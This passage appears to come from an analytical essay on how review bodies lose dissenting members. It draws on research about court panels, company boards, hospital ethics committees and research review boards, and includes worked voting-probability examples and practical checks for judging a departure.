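Research on a much wider range of cases shows that a panel's make-up matters, though usually less. Cohen (2025), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, studied about 640,000 decisions and found that the panel's politics were associated with the outcome in types of case that make up about 90% of the total. Cohen and Dehejia (2024), in *Judges Judging Judges*, found that in published decisions after 2000, panels of three Republican appointees reversed Republican-appointed trial judges about 39% of the time. The rate was 1.5 percentage points higher with one Democratic appointee on the panel, 4.5 points higher with two, and 8.9 points higher with three.

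Those steps are uneven. If judges voted independently, each Democratic appointee would add about three points. The first added only half that, so a lone Democrat moved Republican panels less than expected under independent voting. Going from two Democrats to three added 4.4 points, so a lone Republican held Democratic panels back more than expected. The effect of a single dissenter apparently varies, even within one court system with one set of procedures.

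A reversal isn't necessarily correct, so none of this shows that mixed panels make better decisions. Judges are also unusually safe when they dissent, because they hold their posts for life and can publish their objections. An employee on a company's review body has neither protection, so a lone sceptic there may well have less influence than a lone judge.

### A worked example: five members and two sceptics

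Because the evidence is so uneven, the best way to estimate the effect of a departure is to state some assumptions and work out what follows. Suppose a committee of five is reviewing an unsafe launch. Two members are sceptics, each with a 0.8 probability of voting to block it, and the other three are ordinary members, each with a 0.3 probability. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that the votes are statistically independent.

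If blocking takes a majority, it needs three votes, and there are three ways to get them:

- Both sceptics vote to block (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and so does at least one ordinary member (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657). The chance of both is 0.64 × 0.657 = 0.420.
- Exactly one sceptic votes to block (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32) and so do at least two ordinary members (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). The chance is 0.069.
- Neither sceptic votes to block (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), but all three ordinary members do (0.3³ = 0.027). The chance is 0.001.

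Adding these gives 0.49, so even with two sceptics this committee stops an unsafe launch only about half the time.

If any single member can block, the launch goes ahead only if all five vote for it. The probability of that is 0.2² × 0.7³ = 0.014, so the chance of a block is 99%.

The same method works after a departure. The table also covers an intermediate rule, under which two votes are enough to block a launch. It includes results for a safe launch too, assuming each sceptic votes to block it with probability 0.3 and each ordinary member with probability 0.05.

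| Launch and committee | Chance of a block if it takes three votes (majority) | If it takes two votes | If it takes one vote (veto) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: two sceptics, three ordinary members | 49% | 86% | 99% |
| Unsafe: one sceptic, four ordinary members | 30% | 68% | 95% |
| Unsafe: five ordinary members | 16% | 47% | 83% |
| Unsafe: five ordinary members, each now at 0.15 | 3% | 16% | 56% |
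| Safe: two sceptics, three ordinary members | 1.6% | 15% | 58% |
| Safe: five ordinary members | 0.1% | 2% | 23% |

Under majority rule, replacing both sceptics with ordinary members cuts the chance of a block from 49% to 16%. If the departures also make everyone more timid, so that each member's probability of voting to block falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the chance drops to 3%. Halving each member's probability makes the committee only a sixth as likely to block, because a majority needs several unlikely votes at once. A drop in members' willingness to object can therefore matter as much as a change in membership.

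No experiment supports a drop of 0.15 in particular, but the line-judging results give a rough idea of the effect on the sceptic who stays. Students answered correctly about 91% of the time with a partner and about 63% against a unanimous majority, a fall of roughly three-tenths. If the remaining sceptic's willingness to block falls in the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.56, the chance of a block after one departure is 23% instead of 30%. Students whose partner merely left the room did better than those facing a unanimous majority, so a figure between 23% and 30% seems reasonable for an ordinary resignation. If the remaining sceptic starts voting like an ordinary member, one departure lowers the chance of a block as much as two would, to 16%.

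### Empty seats and members who think alike

The table assumes that somebody fills the vacant seat. If nobody does, the effect depends on what happens in a tie. After one sceptic leaves, the committee has four members. If blocking needs a majority, it takes three votes, and the chance of a block is 18%. But on an American research review board, a study needs a majority to be approved, so two votes against it are enough to block it. Under that rule, the chance of a block is 57%, higher than before the sceptic left. Anyone checking a body with a vacancy should first find out whether a tie blocks, and then consider who the next member will be.

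The assumption most likely to be wrong is that members vote independently. They read the same report, hear the same chair and listen to one another, so their votes tend to go together. At the extreme, if five ordinary members always vote alike, the chance of a block is 30% under every rule, compared with the table's 16% for majority rule and 83% for a veto. The veto's figures are high because each member has a separate chance to notice the problem. If everyone relies on one report and it omits the problem, the five members effectively have only one chance between them.

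### What a veto costs

Giving every member a veto blocks more unsafe launches than majority rule does, but it also blocks far more safe ones. The original committee wrongly blocks 58% of safe launches under a single-member veto, compared with 1.6% under majority rule. Managers who saw more than half of their safe products blocked would have a strong motive to replace the sceptics or remove the veto.

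Suppose that the committee reviews 100 launches, 10 of them unsafe. With both sceptics in place, majority rule stops about 5 of the unsafe launches and 1 of the safe ones. The two-vote rule stops between 8 and 9 unsafe launches and 14 safe ones. The veto stops nearly all 10 unsafe launches, along with 52 safe ones. Moving from majority rule to the two-vote rule is justified if letting an unsafe launch through is at least 3.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Moving from the two-vote rule to a veto is justified only if it is about 30 times as bad. That might be true for a dangerous enough product, and a wrongful block does less harm if it only delays the launch briefly. But for many launches the two-vote rule looks like the better choice.

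The voting rule also affects how much a body depends on its sceptics. Once both have gone, the two-vote committee still stops 47% of unsafe launches, almost as many as the original committee did under majority rule, and it blocks only 2% of safe ones. An organisation that expects to lose its dissenters could offset most of the effect by requiring fewer votes to block a launch. This assumes that members keep voting as before. Some might object less readily if they knew that one or two votes would stop a launch, because they would be easier to blame.

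For an advisory body, the figures give only the chance that it recommends a block. If management follows its advice half the time, a 49% chance of a recommendation means about a 25% chance that the launch stops. The method doesn't fit bodies that decide by discussion very well either, although one can still ask how many members would have to object before the chair recorded an objection.

People with access to a body's minutes can replace the invented probabilities with estimates from each member's voting record. They should try a high and a low value for each, because a few dozen votes are too few to estimate the probabilities precisely. Outsiders usually know only whether launches went ahead, and can infer very little from that. Under majority rule, the original committee would approve three unsafe launches in a row about 13% of the time, and the committee without its sceptics about 59%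 of the time. Three approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence of a change even if all three launches were unsafe, which an outsider seldom knows.

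## How to tell why the dissenters left

Outsiders seldom see how a review body votes, but they often hear when a member leaves. What they can conclude from a departure depends on why the person left. It can cause later failures if the body has lost someone who would have stopped a dangerous launch. It can also be a symptom of failures already under way, if the person left because they saw trouble coming. Or it may be unrelated to any failure, since dissenters also retire, fall ill and get better job offers.

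The right response depends on why the dissenter left. If they retired, a replacement who is just as willing to object can make up for the loss. But if they left because a dangerous product was nearly ready, the urgent task is to examine the product, and a replacement may arrive too late to do it. The explanations can also overlap, as when a researcher quits over one bad launch and leaves fewer people to oppose the next.

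### Why the most critical people may leave first

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Exit means leaving it, and voice means speaking up to try to fix it. Loyal people are more likely to stay and speak up.

Hirschman was interested in cases where losing customers, and the money they bring in, fails to discipline a business. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* describes his example of the Nigerian railways. Businesses with cargo to ship had the most reason to complain about poor service, but they switched to trucks. Managers cared little about the lost business because the government subsidised the railways, and the customers most likely to complain had gone. In Hirschman's words, the exit of an organisation's most valuable members can leave voice "fatally weakened".

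A safety body at a rich company may be in a similar position. The company can usually do without any one researcher, so a single resignation puts little pressure on management. The people who care most about safety have the strongest motive to go, and they can leave easily if other employers want them. Managers may even be glad to see them leave. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's remark that people in power may gain by creating "some limited opportunities for exit" for those whose voice is uncomfortable. A generous severance package or an attractive transfer could be one such opportunity.

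Being able to leave easily can also help dissenters. Someone who could quickly find another job risks less by objecting, and managers may listen more carefully to a person they would hate to lose. The harm comes when dissenters leave, so good jobs elsewhere don't by themselves show that a review body is losing its critics.

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a slower process in his attraction-selection-attrition model. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, employers choose the applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. The people who remain become more alike over time, even if nobody intends it. If the model is right, a review body could lose its sceptics without a quarrel or a dismissal, and recruitment would not restore the balance, because the same preferences determine who joins. However, the model is about personality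 and values, which need not determine how someone judges a launch.

### How groups treat someone who keeps objecting

Hirschman and Schneider explain why a dissenter might choose to leave, but a group can also push a dissenter out. The classic experiment on this is in Stanley Schachter's *Deviation, rejection, and communication* (1951). Schachter set up student clubs that discussed how to treat a young offender. Three people in each club were secretly working for him. One agreed with the club's general view, one opposed it at first but gradually came round, and one, the "deviate", opposed it throughout.

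Members then ranked one another by whom they would most like to keep if the club had to shrink. They ranked the deviate lowest, especially in the more cohesive clubs, but accepted the person who had come to agree with them about as readily as the one who had agreed all along. They also tended to give the deviate the dullest committee work. They had addressed many of their remarks to the deviate during the discussion, though in the clubs that rejected the deviate most strongly, some members eventually stopped doing so.

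Wesselmann and colleagues repeated Schachter's experiment in 2014. Members again voted against the deviate, but the effect was smaller. The finding about committee work did not replicate, and the pattern of communication showed only a trend in the original direction. There is therefore reasonable evidence that groups want to be rid of a persistent objector, but less evidence for the subtler signs of that desire.

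The clubs' acceptance of the person who came round to the group's view may matter as much for a review body as their rejection of the deviate. If giving in restores a member's standing, some dissenters will choose that over leaving. Cohesive clubs also rejected the deviate more strongly, which is a reason for caution about the experiments in which friendly groups censored themselves less. People may find it easier to raise an objection among friends but harder to keep raising it after everyone else has decided.

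### What happened at companies after directors left

The best evidence on what departures mean comes from company boards. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) followed independent directors, who have no other material tie to the company, at 2,282 American firms from 1999 to 2010. They recorded 7,154 departures. Most were easy to predict, because directors over 69 were far more likely to leave than younger ones.

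They used three definitions of a surprising departure. The simplest counted anyone who left before turning 70, which covered 56% of departures. For the second, they built a statistical model from facts about each director, such as age, other jobs and poor attendance, and counted a departure as a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was above 75%. The third added facts about the firm to the model, including its recent performance, to exclude directors whom a struggling firm had probably pushed out. The second and third definitions each covered about 30% of departures.

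Surprise departures preceded trouble more often than chance would explain. On the two stricter definitions, the firms' shares returned roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month less over the following year than those of firms that had lost no independent director. The firms' operating performance also worsened. They were about 25% more likely to have to correct their accounts because of irregularities and about 24% more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud. They also made worse acquisitions and had more sudden falls in their share price. Expected departures were not followed by any of these problems.

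These percentages sound larger than they are because most of the events are rare. Fahlenbrach and colleagues combined corrected accounts, lawsuits, bad acquisitions and sudden share-price falls into one measure, and found at least one of them in 18.8% of firm-years. A surprise departure raised the probability by about 3 percentage points. Nearly four firms in five had no such event in the year after a surprise departure, so treating each departure as proof of hidden trouble would usually be wrong.

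Fahlenbrach and colleagues then asked whether the departures caused the trouble. Directors who resign may have foreseen a scandal, so the researchers looked at 124 deaths, which were not attempts to avoid one. If losing a director does harm, firms should also get into trouble after a death. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in surprise departures came from deaths and tested whether that part alone predicted bad outcomes. That part had no statistically significant effect on operating performance or on the combined measure. They concluded that directors mostly leave because they expect trouble, either to protect their reputations or to avoid the extra work.

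An earlier version of the study, *The dark side of outside directors* (2010), gives another reason to believe this. When a firm corrects its accounts or faces a fraud lawsuit, the alleged wrongdoing usually happened months earlier, while the director was still on the board, so the departure can't have caused it.

The test using deaths included so few of them that it could easily miss a real effect. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, they estimated that a departure raised the probability of a bad event by 3.6 percentage points. That is slightly more than the increase they had set out to explain, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also found weak evidence that departures were a cause of sudden share-price falls. The estimates for lawsuits and corrected accounts were small and negative, which fits their conclusion better.

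Death removes directors whatever their opinions, and most directors rarely oppose management. A board that copes well with losing a typical member might still cope badly with losing its only sceptic. So the study supports treating an unexpected departure as a possible warning, but it can't show that losing a dissenter is harmless.

### What happens to directors who vote no

Since 2004, China has required listed firms to publish how individual directors vote, which few countries do. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case up to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. This happened in about 0.6% of board meetings. Roughly 70% of the contested proposals had only one dissenter, and 92% of all contested proposals passed.

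Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of directors who dissented left before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of fellow board members who had not dissented. Dissenters were also reappointed less often, at a rate of 44.6% against 55.6%. But dissenters who sat on several boards were no more likely than their colleagues to leave the other boards, so they don't seem to have been giving up directorships in general. The extra departures were probably due to something about the company where they dissented, or their relations with it.

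Studies disagree about how dissent affects the rest of a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found a small gain, an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies over three years. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2018) looked at formal opinions instead of votes and found that directors who said no tended to lose seats. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (Ma and Khanna, 2013) found that dissenters were more likely to leave the market for directorships altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. The risk of losing the seat where the director objected is better established than any effect elsewhere.

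Ma and Khanna also found that 27% of dissent came in the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left, a period that made up only 4% of an average director's tenure. Directors also dissented more often after the chair who had appointed them left. Ma and Khanna interpret this as reciprocity, with directors deferring to the person who gave them the job until the relationship is about to end. If that is right, some people who look like new dissenters have had objections for years.

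Chinese boards differ from Western ones in that the state controls many of the companies and the Communist Party regularly moves chairs from one board to another. Recorded dissent may also be rare partly because it must be disclosed. Khanna and Ma suspect that boards work harder to settle disputes they would otherwise have to publish. But dissent was also rare in a study of Israeli boards cited by Jiang and colleagues, where directors disagreed with the chief executive at about 2% of meetings.

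### Six checks on a real departure

Six checks can make some explanations for a dissenter's departure much less likely, though no single fact will settle why they left. Most of the checks need only public information and a few conversations.

The first step is to place the departure on a timeline with the launches, disputes and incidents around it, and to try to establish when any later failure began. If a flaw was already in the product when the dissenter left, the departure did not create it, although the dissenter may have been the last person who would have caught it. If the flaw arose in work that began afterwards, the departure could be a cause. A departure close to a launch proves little at a company that launches something every month. A burst of objections just before someone leaves is also ambiguous. The objections may have provoked a dismissal, but Ma and Khanna's result suggests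 that people who already know they are leaving speak more freely. Some may also want their objections on record. Jiang and colleagues report that regulators in China punished directors less often if they had dissented.

The stated reason is easy to find but usually uninformative. After 2004, American companies had to announce directors' departures. In the set of announcements that Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined, only two of those for surprise departures cited disagreement with management. Most gave no reason or a personal one, such as too many commitments. The 2010 version of their paper cites research by Bar-Hava and Segal on 900 departures, which found that the risk of a lawsuit rose whatever reason the director had given. A director who cites personal reasons may therefore have left for any reason. An open statement of disagreement is more informative, because the speaker risks losing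 friends and future work by making it, but it shows only what the person believed, not whether they were right.

Where a person goes next can help show whether they objected to one employer or wanted to leave the field. In the 2010 version, directors who left unexpectedly and joined another board tended to move from smaller, riskier, poorly performing firms to larger, more stable ones. This pattern is consistent with directors foreseeing trouble, but also with ordinary ambition. A safety researcher who takes the same job at a competitor probably doesn't object to the work itself. Someone who leaves without another job arranged may have left in protest or had no choice, and telling which requires other evidence.

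If others followed the dissenters, they may all have left for the same reason, which need not have been safety. A competitor may have hired the whole team, or a new chief executive may have reorganised it. In the American study, a change of chief executive in the previous year made a director about 26% more likely to leave. If colleagues who favoured launching left at the same rate as the sceptics, a general upheaval is the likelier explanation. If only the sceptics left, their views probably had something to do with it, though this can't show whether they chose to leave or management forced them out.

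How management filled the seat is better evidence of the damage than of the motive. A company can lose a sceptic to retirement and still replace them with someone who never objects. The relevant facts are how long the seat stayed empty, who chose the successor, and what the successor had said about risk before taking the job. A few quiet months are not enough to judge a new member. Chinese directors in their first term, who still needed management's support for a second, dissented less than second-term directors on the same board.

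The last check is whether more people left than usual. Independent directors in the American sample left at a rate of 7.5% a year. If the members of a ten-person committee leave independently at that rate, the chance of losing three or more in a year is about 3%. At a hypothetical turnover rate of 15%, the chance is about 18%. Three departures that would be unusual on a corporate board could therefore be routine on a technical team. The best baseline is the body's own past turnover, or turnover in similar teams at the same company that don't work on safety. Even if the chance is only 3% per committee, journalists watching thirty committees should expect to see about one lose that many members each year through ordinary turnover.

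Who left can reveal more than how many left. Suppose three of the ten members leave for reasons unrelated to their opinions. There are 120 possible sets of three, so the chance that they are the three most sceptical is less than 1%. The chance that they include at least two of those three is about 18%, which would not be surprising. This calculation only works if the ranking of members by scepticism comes from votes or minutes that predate the departures. A ranking made afterwards will tend to put people who left angrily at the top, because they are easy to remember as sceptics.

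Suppose the old minutes show that the three members who left were the most sceptical. One resigned without comment, and management let the other two's terms lapse and gave their seats to people from the product team. Chance is then a poor explanation. Foresight could explain the resignation but not the lapsed terms, because those two members did not choose to leave. Removal for dissent becomes the main suspicion, and the next step is to check whether management also dropped members who had usually voted to launch. If it did, a policy of rotating everyone could account for the lapsed terms, leaving only the resignation to explain.

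## How to check the membership: evidence from hospital ethics committees and research review boards

Knowing why a dissenter left doesn't tell you who remains to object. Useful evidence on this comes from American medicine, where researchers have surveyed, interviewed and recorded members of the two main kinds of review body: hospital ethics committees, which mostly advise on patients' care, and research review boards (IRBs), which can refuse to let a study start.

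### Who handles ethics cases in American hospitals

Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) surveyed a sample of 600 general hospitals for *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, repeating questions that Ellen Fox and others had asked in 1999 and 2000 (reported in 2007). They estimated that 86% of hospitals had an ethics consultation service, which advises staff, patients and relatives who disagree about care or are unsure what to do.

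Most people who do this work have jobs usually found in hospitals. On average, 24% of those who had handled cases in the past year were physicians, 23% nurses, 11% social workers, 10% chaplains, 9% administrators and 4% lay people. The mix has broadened since 2000, when 34% were physicians and 31% nurses, but lay people are still rare.

These figures describe the people who handle cases, who may be only a few of the committee's members. *The Evolution of American Hospital Ethics Committees*, a systematic review of almost 40 years of studies, found that full committees had grown and included a larger share of nurses and people from the community. But only 16% of hospitals with an active service usually bring a case to the full committee, down from 23% in 2000. Most use a small team, and 19% usually rely on a single consultant. A sceptic can therefore belong to a committee and never see the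 cases that matter. Anyone checking a review body should ask who took part in its last few decisions as well as who belongs to it.

The typical service handled three cases a year, the same as in 2000. The median was 32 in hospitals with at least 500 beds and one in hospitals with fewer than 100. With so few cases, it is hard to tell from outcomes whether a committee is willing to object. A committee that would oppose the doctors in one case out of ten would still have a 73% chance of not opposing them in a year of three cases. Only 19% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating their service, down from 28%.

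The services were also more likely to speak one-to-one with clinicians (91% did so often or always) than with patients or relatives (70%). A committee member from outside the hospital may therefore still depend on the hospital's account of the case.

### Lo's warning about groupthink

In 1987 the physician Bernard Lo warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that hospital ethics committees were vulnerable to groupthink. The worry was reasonable because members often work together, they meet behind closed doors, and people consult them hoping for an agreed answer.

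Research since then has mostly described the committees rather than tested Lo's idea. Fox and colleagues compared 46 items between their two surveys, none of which recorded whether the people handling a case had disagreed. Annas and Grodin (2016), in *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts*, argued that ethics committees have had no measurable role in reducing conflicts over treatment at the end of life. Groupthink could explain this, but so could the committees seeing too few cases or having too little power. Lo's warning is still a plausible hypothesis, and testing it properly would require records of members' opinions before and after their meetings.

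### Texas, where the committee's decision has legal effect

Most American ethics committees can only advise, so a weak committee doesn't change the decision. Committees in Texas have more power under the Texas Advance Directives Act of 1999. Suppose a patient who cannot communicate is on a ventilator, and the family wants the treatment to continue but the doctor thinks it is inappropriate. A hospital committee reviews the doctor's refusal. If the committee sides with the doctor, the hospital has to help look for another provider willing to treat the patient. After a waiting period, the hospital may withdraw the treatment against the family's wishes, and the law protects doctors who followed the procedure from liability.

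Robert Truog, a physician and ethicist, objected in 2007 that the members of these committees were mostly doctors, nurses and other hospital insiders. Even if they meant well, they shared the outlook of the clinicians whose decision they were judging. National figures on who handles ethics cases suggest his description was fair.

Ethics committees need some clinicians, because a panel of lay people would struggle to judge whether a treatment could still help and would probably lean on the treating doctor's opinion. But this doesn't justify a committee made up almost entirely of clinicians. The law does remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. No. 3162*, a draft of the amendment passed in 2023, bars the attending physician from belonging to the committee during the review, though excluding one doctor does little about colleagues' loyalty to that doctor.

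Counting how often committees side with doctors doesn't show whether they are deferential, because doctors choose which cases to bring. If a committee agrees with them nine times out of ten, it may be deferring to them, or the doctors may be bringing only cases in which they are clearly right because they know it would reject the others.

According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023), almost everyone involved was frustrated with the 1999 law by 2023, and the amendment took hundreds of hours of negotiation. The amendment extended the waiting period from 10 days to 25. According to a Texas Hospital Association summary, families now get seven days' notice of the committee's meeting instead of 48 hours, and the committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life. The extra time could help a family find a lawyer or another hospital,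 but it doesn't put an outsider on the committee.

The amendment also made hospitals report their use of the procedure. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) says the state received no reports for the last four months of 2023. This is weak evidence that hospitals weren't using the procedure, because they have up to 180 days to file. No report for that period was due before the end of February 2024. But the later reports are also nearly empty, and Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) offers four possible reasons. Hospitals may be settling disputes by talking to families, families may be giving in because they expect to lose, doctors may be giving in to avoid a cumbersome process and bad publicity, or hospitals may be failing to report.

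In two of these explanations, people change their behaviour because of what they expect the procedure to lead to. The committee could therefore be affecting many cases it never hears, for better or worse.

### Why a low refusal rate can mean two opposite things

The same difficulty affects research review boards, which have much clearer powers to refuse. If a board turns down very few studies, it may be too weak to say no, or researchers may know what it would refuse and remove it before they apply.

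The refusal rate can mislead badly, as a made-up example shows. Suppose researchers plan 100 studies a year, and 20 of the plans are unsafe as first drafted. A strict board catches 80% of the unsafe studies it sees. Researchers know this, so they fix 15 of the 20 before applying. The other five are still unsafe when they reach the board, which refuses four and approves one.

Now suppose that its sceptics leave and the board catches only 20%. At first the researchers don't notice and go on fixing their plans. After a while they learn that they no longer need to, and submit all 20 unsafe plans as drafted. (To keep things simple, the board never refuses a safe study.)

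| Per 100 studies | Strict board | Just after the sceptics leave | After researchers have noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe studies submitted | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Unsafe studies refused | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Unsafe studies approved | 1 | 4 | 16 |

The refusal rate falls from 4% to 1% and then returns to 4%. Someone watching only that rate would think the board had recovered, even though it was approving 16 times as many unsafe studies as before. Refusals are therefore most informative soon after a departure, before applicants have adjusted. The example also suggests that a weakened board can still do some good for a while because of its reputation.

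Any such count should include required changes and delays as well as refusals. For instance, Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Organization Policy on Quorum, Voting Status of IRB Alternate Members* allows the board to table a study, and a tabled study that never returns to the board won't appear among the refusals.

But a high rate of required changes can mislead too, because some changes are trivial. *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* (2013) reports research in which informed consent came up at every board meeting, but members far less consistently discussed how a study's risks compared with its benefits. Some may have made that comparison privately while reading the application. Still, a board could ask for a better consent form in every study without considering whether the study should go ahead. It would be more useful to count the changes that reduced a risk, such as a lower dose or fewer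 participants, and compare the counts before and after a dissenter left.

One way to tell weakness from adaptation is to look at newcomers' applications, because people who have never dealt with the board have had less chance to learn what it refuses. If the board seldom asks newcomers for anything substantial either, it is more likely to be weak. Another way is to compare early drafts with the final submissions. If applicants removed dangerous procedures after asking the board's staff for advice, the board had an effect that its votes don't show.

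The most direct way to test a board is to give it a study that it ought to refuse. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported that it had invented a company and a surgical gel and asked three independent review boards to approve a trial in humans. Two refused and one approved it. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often such boards fail, but because the proposal was known to be bad, the approval could not be explained by the applicant having fixed the problems before submitting it. A company could test its own review body in the same way if the members could not easily spot the fake.

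HHS's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* notes that nobody yet has a validated measure of how well boards protect the people in studies. The available outcome data therefore don't support claims that a certain kind of membership makes research safer.

### Who speaks at the meetings

Recordings at least show which members take part. Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied board meetings at eight large American academic medical centres. The chairs and the primary reviewers, who read an application closely and present it to the others, contributed a lot to the discussion, while the other members said little. Candilis and colleagues inferred that smaller boards might do the same work just as well.

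That may be true of routine reviews, but it is risky to assume the same about dissent, because a quiet member still has a vote and might speak up on the rare occasion when a study looked dangerous. The recordings do suggest that some departures matter much more than others. Losing a sceptical chair, or a sceptic who often serves as primary reviewer, could change nearly every discussion, whereas losing a member who rarely spoke might change very few.

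Members from outside the institution had a less predictable role. In Lidz, Simon and colleagues' *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), they were seldom primary reviewers and hesitated to take the role. They were also less active than other members as second or third reviewers. But they were much more active when they weren't assigned to an application, and raised more points about what the consent form told participants. Lidz and colleagues thought these members gave a non-scientist's view more than the community's. That view is valuable on a consent form, but a non-scientist may not be able to tell that a safety test was badly designed.

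Review board members nearly always vote together, whatever they say in discussion. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed review boards for a book, told Inside Higher Ed that their meetings were all about persuading colleagues. The strongest dissent she saw was an abstention, and some members had voted against their own wishes. A unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence about whether a board has sceptics, and the minutes' account of the discussion is more useful than the tally.

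The order of speaking may also matter. *The Science of Meetings* (2022), a paper by the commercial review company WCG, warns that if an influential member speaks first and forcefully in favour of a study, the others tend to approve it, even when most of them had planned to vote against it. The paper is not a study of WCG's boards, but its warning is consistent with the experiments on directive leaders. Having members write down their opinions before anyone speaks would be a simple precaution, and would also leave a record of disagreements that disappeared during the meeting.

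### Commercial boards and in-house boards

One weakness of a board made up of an institution's own staff is that members may have to judge people who can affect their careers. *From anonymity to "open doors"*, an interview study, describes a scientist new to a board who was appalled by a colleague's poorly planned study but unwilling to approach him about it outside the meeting. Some boards keep reviewers' names from the applicants for this reason. However, *Members of the Same Club*, another interview study, describes a junior doctor who kept telling the senior doctors in his department what was wrong with their studies, even after the board had told him he could step aside.

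Commercial boards remove much of this pressure because their members don't work for the institution doing the research. IFP, a think tank that favours wider use of independent boards, argues that a board that doesn't answer to a university's leadership can make decisions without pressure from internal politics or powerful researchers. It also says that such boards compete on speed and service. Critics object to this competition because an applicant who pays for the review can take its business elsewhere. Health Care Ethics USA quotes a defender of commercial boards who accepts that they are businesses and must be "cognizant of client expectations".

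Neither argument shows which kind of board is more willing to refuse a dangerous study. A fair comparison is difficult because commercial boards have been reluctant to let researchers observe them, and even a difference in refusal rates could come from the kinds of study each board receives. In the government's test, one of the three independent boards approved the fake trial, so independence from the applicant's institution doesn't guarantee a refusal. Moving a review outside the organisation replaces one source of pressure with another, so a check of either kind of board could include who has the power to take away the reviewers' income.

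### Five things to check about the members

The share of members who work for the organisation is easy to find out. According to AAUP, the American university teachers' association, American research boards must have at least five members, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. One outsider is 20% of a board of five but less than 5% of a board of 22. The National Academies report that two national advisory bodies have recommended that members of the public make up at least a quarter of each board, which would mean at least six people on a board of 22.

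The one-quarter threshold is a judgement. No outcome data show that harm to patients falls when a board passes it, and a company's staff may include tougher critics than the outsiders it picks. It also helps to check attendance, because a board can hold a valid meeting without its only outsider. The federal rule requires a majority of members and at least one non-scientist to be present, as UAMS's *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance* points out, but the non-scientist can be an employee. Johns Hopkins normally has an outside member at every meeting, which the rule doesn't require.

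The next thing to check is who appoints the members, especially who chose the dissenter's successor. According to Northwestern University's *IRB Membership and Operations* (2025), department chairs suggest some new members, the board's office approaches others, and current members recommend some. These are sensible ways to find competent people, but any of them could produce members much like the existing ones. If the managers whose projects are under review pick the replacements, a full board is little evidence of independence. The evidence on appointments is somewhat better than the evidence on the share of outsiders, because it includes votes. Chinese company directors dissented more often once the chair who had appointed them was gone. This is evidence about directors' willingness to object, not about whether their objections made anyone safer.

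Length of term matters mainly because a member who needs reappointment has a reason to keep quiet. The Chinese directors also dissented less in their first term, when they still wanted a second. Northwestern's members serve three years and can renew for as long as they wish, which gives management fewer chances to drop someone than the one-year terms on OpenAI's advisory group. The best length is a matter of judgement, because very long service may make members too comfortable with the applicants, while rapid turnover leaves few people who remember earlier mistakes. Relias Media's *Meeting management ABCs from an expert IRB chair* describes a University of Florida board of 22 on which about 60% of members had served less than two years and only four had served more than 15. If those four were also its main sceptics, losing two of them would do far more damage than losing two typical members.

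Expertise is harder to assess from a list of names. Fox and colleagues found that only about 8% of the people handling ethics cases in American hospitals had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% had learned the work without direct supervision. That doesn't prove that they gave bad advice. A safety review body needs at least one remaining member who can understand the kind of evidence the dissenter questioned without asking the project's own team to explain it. The recordings offer some support for this, since the people who presented applications did much of the talking, but the argument rests mostly on common sense.

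Finally, a lone sceptic needs an ally, because many outside members are in a weak position to object alone. In a study described in Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*, 94% of lay members reported good experiences with their scientist colleagues, but 88% had occasionally experienced disrespect or intimidation. One said that the non-professionals on his panel never joined the discussion. A second sceptic could make it easier to speak, as a single ally did in Asch's experiments, and it might be enough for that ally to ask only for more evidence.

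This check has the strongest experimental support of the five, although nobody has tested it on a hospital committee that had just lost a member. One can apply it by checking who else raised concerns about the last few studies or launches the dissenter opposed. If two of those people remain and still have access to the evidence, the body has probably kept some ability to object. If the dissenter was always alone, a single new sceptic would be in the same position, so it would be better to appoint two.

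## How to check the reporting line: evidence from corporate risk committees

A review body can keep its sceptics and still stop objecting if the executive whose plans it reviews controls their pay or can dismiss them. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from banking. American law requires larger banks to have risk committees and risk officers, and researchers have compared how banks with different arrangements fared in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. But most of these studies measure a bank's losses or riskiness, and can't show how often anyone there said no.

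### What the committee and the risk officer do

The directors on a bank's risk committee approve its risk policies, but they get much of their information from the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for measuring risk across the bank. This officer oversees limits, such as a maximum on loans to property developers, and reports breaches and new dangers to the committee. A good risk officer therefore both dissents and keeps the committee informed.

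Congress required larger banks to have a risk committee and a chief risk officer in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have the committee by July 2015, and those with at least $50 billion also had to have the officer. In 2018 Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion.

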